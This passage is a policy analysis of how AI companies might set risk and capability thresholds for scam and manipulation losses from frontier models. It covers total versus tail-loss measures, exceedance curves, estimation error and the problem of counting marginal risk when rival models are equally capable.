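This threshold could read: "Over 12 months, releasing the model would add at least $50 million to losses from manipulation, compared with a world without generative AI." Any of the changes in the table would cross it. A company would have to combine usage records, experiments and case files, and estimate what each factor would be without the model. The model might also cross the threshold after release without changing, if its use grew enough.

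A threshold based on total losses would not reflect how those losses are spread, since taking $5 from each of 10 million people counts the same as taking $5 million from each of ten.

Small changes in the assumptions could greatly change the result. If the model doubled the total loss from $50 million to $100 million, a company that set each of the three factors 20% too low would estimate a total of $51.2 million. It would then put the added harm at $1.2 million instead of $50 million, although no single assumption would look unreasonable.

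Even an honest estimate could be far off. If the number of contacts is typically off by a factor of 2, the success rate by 5 and the average loss by 3, and these errors are independent, multiplying the three figures would give an estimate that is typically off by a factor of about eight. If the estimate were $50 million, the true figure could easily be $6 million or $400 million. An error in the average loss would matter less if the same figure were used with and without the model, because it couldn't make an increase look like a decrease.

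### A threshold for tail loss

A tail threshold could be set at an average loss of $200,000 among the worst-hit 1% of the model's victims, or 100 of the 10,000 victims in the example. The average loss across all victims, $5,000, does not determine whether the model reaches this threshold. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the worst-hit 1% lose about $108,000 on average, which is below the threshold. With an index of 1.2, they lose about $232,000 on average, and the model exceeds it.

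The two results fall on either side of an index of about 1.25. An estimate of 1.25 from 100 large losses would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.5, so the tail loss could be anywhere from about $110,000 to $490,000, even if the average loss were known exactly. Before release, a company would have no records of losses from the model, so it would have to look for abilities that large losses probably require, such as keeping up a false relationship for months, finding out how much someone owns or talking them through a bank transfer.

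A rise in contacts would not trip this threshold either. With ten times as many contacts, ten times as many people would lose their savings, but the average loss for the worst-hit 1% would stay the same.

Adding victims with small losses would even make the model look safer. Suppose the model also took $50 from each of another 90,000 people. The worst-hit 1% would now be 1,000 people instead of 100, and with a tail index of 1.5 their average loss would fall from $108,000 to about $23,000, even though total losses would have risen by $4.5 million. A company could get the same result without changing the model by defining "victim" more loosely. Counting the losses above a fixed amount would avoid this problem.

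### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve plots how often losses above each size occur. To draw one from a year of records, an evaluator chooses an amount, counts the losses larger than it, and repeats this for every amount. The curve starts at the total number of victims, the area under it is the total loss, and its far end shows how often the largest losses happen. It therefore contains the information needed for all three measures. With a tail index of 1.5, the example gives these yearly counts:

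| Size of loss | Without the model | Twice the contacts or success rate | Every loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Over $10,000 | 680 | 1,360 | 1,920 |
| Over $100,000 | 22 | 43 | 61 |
| Over $1 million | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The last two columns have the same expected loss, $100 million. Doubling contacts or the success rate moves the curve up, so losses of every size become twice as common. Doubling every loss moves the curve to the right, so large losses become nearly three times as common while the number of victims stays the same.

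Safety regulators use similar curves for deaths. An F/N diagram plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A regulator can draw a limit across the diagram and reject a plant whose curve goes above it at any point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the acceptable frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million per year, under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. This 100,000-fold difference suggests that the limits depend heavily on value judgements.

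Many regulators forbid any risk above an upper limit and accept any risk below a lower one. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For transporting dangerous substances, the British upper limit is one in 10,000 per year, 100 times the lower limit.

A limit for the scams in the example might allow 1,000 losses a year of more than $10,000, 30 of more than $100,000 and one of more than $1 million. The curve without the model stays within this limit, while the two altered curves exceed it at all three sizes. A scam that took $15,000 from each of 2,000 people would also exceed the limit, because it allows only 1,000 losses of more than $10,000, even though the scam's total of $30 million is lower than the total without the model. If that result seemed too strict, the limit would have to allow more losses of that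 size.

Regulators often set one limit on an individual's risk of death and another on accidents that kill many people. Manipulation would need a similar pair of limits. A faulty update that cost a million people $100 each would add no losses over $10,000 to a curve that counts each person's loss separately, so a second curve would have to count all the losses from one cause as a single event.

Dividing a risk into categories can also weaken a limit. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three. But a company that divided manipulation into ten types of scam and applied the full limit to each would allow ten times as much harm as a single limit on the total.

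### From acceptable losses to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company could require that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies would set this limit first, then use it to find the capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, companies would continue to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

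One argument for starting with risk is that a common unit would let a company apply the same standard to manipulation and cyberattacks. Another is that setting the limit in advance would make it harder to decide later that whatever risk a model posed was acceptable. On this view, increases in risk should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

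The example shows how a company could work backwards. If it accepts no more than $50 million in added harm, the total can't exceed $100 million. With an average loss of $5,000, the highest acceptable success rate depends on the number of contacts:

| Contacts | Highest acceptable success rate | Change from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2% | Twice as high |
| 15 million | 0.13% | A third higher |
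| 20 million | 0.1% | None |
| 40 million | 0.05% | Half as high |

The company can't say what success rate is dangerous until it has estimated how many people scammers will reach with the model's help. If that number grew after release, the company would have to set a stricter capability threshold.

Companies have made little progress towards stating what losses they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 3% for defining risk tolerance. That framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", a phrase also used in Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold. The paper recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk in terms of probability and severity.

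*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that companies often leave out safety margins too. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. For instance, if the true success rate could be twice the measured rate, a company should act when the measured rate reaches half the limit.

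### Early attempts to estimate the losses

The most developed method is SaferAI's, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It divides a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these figures with and without AI, and a computer combines thousands of random draws from their estimates. This produces estimates such as "a 10% probability of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which is one point on an exceedance curve for yearly losses. SaferAI intends the method to cover harmful manipulation but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

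Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied it to nine types of attack. With the AI available in late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of them. The largest proportional increase was in phishing and email fraud by amateurs, the type closest to manipulation. None of the four factors was the main cause across all nine, so a threshold for any single factor would have missed some of the increase.

These results are tentative. Most of the estimates came from a language model simulating several experts. For the one attack that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the language model's. In two cases AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out some of the largest values. The researchers also had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they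 used tests of hacking skill even for phishing. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The method is weakest for tail loss. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much losses vary between victims, so Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling those separately. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes an approach closer to insurance, treating the number of AI disasters and the size of each one as separate random quantities. This allows for a heavy tail, but someone still has to estimate its shape.

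Expert surveys could help when there are no records of losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years. An evaluator could turn such estimates into an exceedance curve, though the curve would reflect expert opinion rather than recorded losses.

### Are the numbers too precise?

A figure such as $50 million can look more certain than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different risks. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significant". If a company predicted that AI would increase losses tenfold and losses did not rise, it would have to review its estimates.

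That reply works only for large effects. An extra $50 million would be about 0.4% of the fraud losses that people reported to the FTC in 2024, too little to distinguish from yearly changes. Wide ranges answer the objection better. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses bands that span orders of magnitude. A company could likewise report added harm of "$10 million to $100 million", but it would need to decide in advance which end of the range had to cross the threshold.

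Estimates can also be biased, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different outside assessor estimate each step. An assessor who estimated only the success rate would find it harder to adjust it to keep the total below the limit.

### The same model can pose different risks

Losses depend on who uses a model and how, so a threshold based on them is arguably not a threshold for the model's capability. With the success rate and average loss from the example, a private release that led to 10,000 scam contacts would cost victims $50,000, while a public release of the same model that led to 10 million would cost them $50 million.

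Such a threshold would more accurately be called a threshold for a particular release, and a company would reassess it whenever it gave the model to many more people or let it make payments. Google DeepMind already accepts that small private releases may be much less risky than large public ones. But its rule for judging safeguards on a model that has reached a misuse threshold refers to the increase in the "likelihood of harm" and doesn't mention severity. If access to bank accounts doubled the average loss but the number of victims stayed the same, that likelihood wouldn't change. Elsewhere, the framework lists the consequences of misuse as one factor the company could consider.

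Reassessment is much less useful once a company has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because the company can no longer withdraw the model or limit how many people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that comparing a model with others at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. The company would therefore need to base its estimate on the widest use it considered plausible.

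A developer of a general-purpose model also can't foresee every use or reasonably take responsibility for all of them. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only direct harms. For manipulation, that could mean counting a victim's lost savings but not the donations an honest charity lost because people had become suspicious.

### What if a rival's model is just as capable?

Some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

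Even if the reasoning behind this is right about each model, it can be wrong about all of them together. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, scammers can switch freely between them, and the three models together add $50 million to yearly losses. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, so each has a marginal harm of zero. In a LessWrong discussion, *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, but the example shows that it can be much lower.

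An equal split would instead assign each company about $17 million of the $50 million. That would be fairer, but it would leave all three below a $50 million threshold. A limit on combined losses would avoid this, though it would require a regulator or an agreement between the companies. A single company could decide whether its model had reached the threshold by comparing it with a world without AI. It could use the comparison with rivals only to judge whether withholding the model would help. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of these baselines they use.

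### Should companies judge capability apart from losses?

A company can measure how often a model succeeds at manipulating people before release, but losses also depend on criminals, banks and victims. If banks began to delay large transfers and the average loss halved, the model would be just as manipulative. A company that waited for evidence of losses would also act only after people had lost money. These are good reasons to use a capability test to trigger safeguards.

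Trial results don't show where to set the threshold. A 10-point effect is not obviously a better cutoff than a 5-point or 20-point one, and choosing one requires an estimate of what would happen outside the trial. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict. Ignoring the number of contacts could just as easily make them too lenient.

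A company can keep the two questions separate by keeping the same test and updating the threshold at which it acts. If transfer delays cut the average loss from $5,000 to $2,500, the highest acceptable success rate with 10 million contacts would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. If contacts then doubled, it would return to 0.2%, although the model's measured success rate would be the same throughout.
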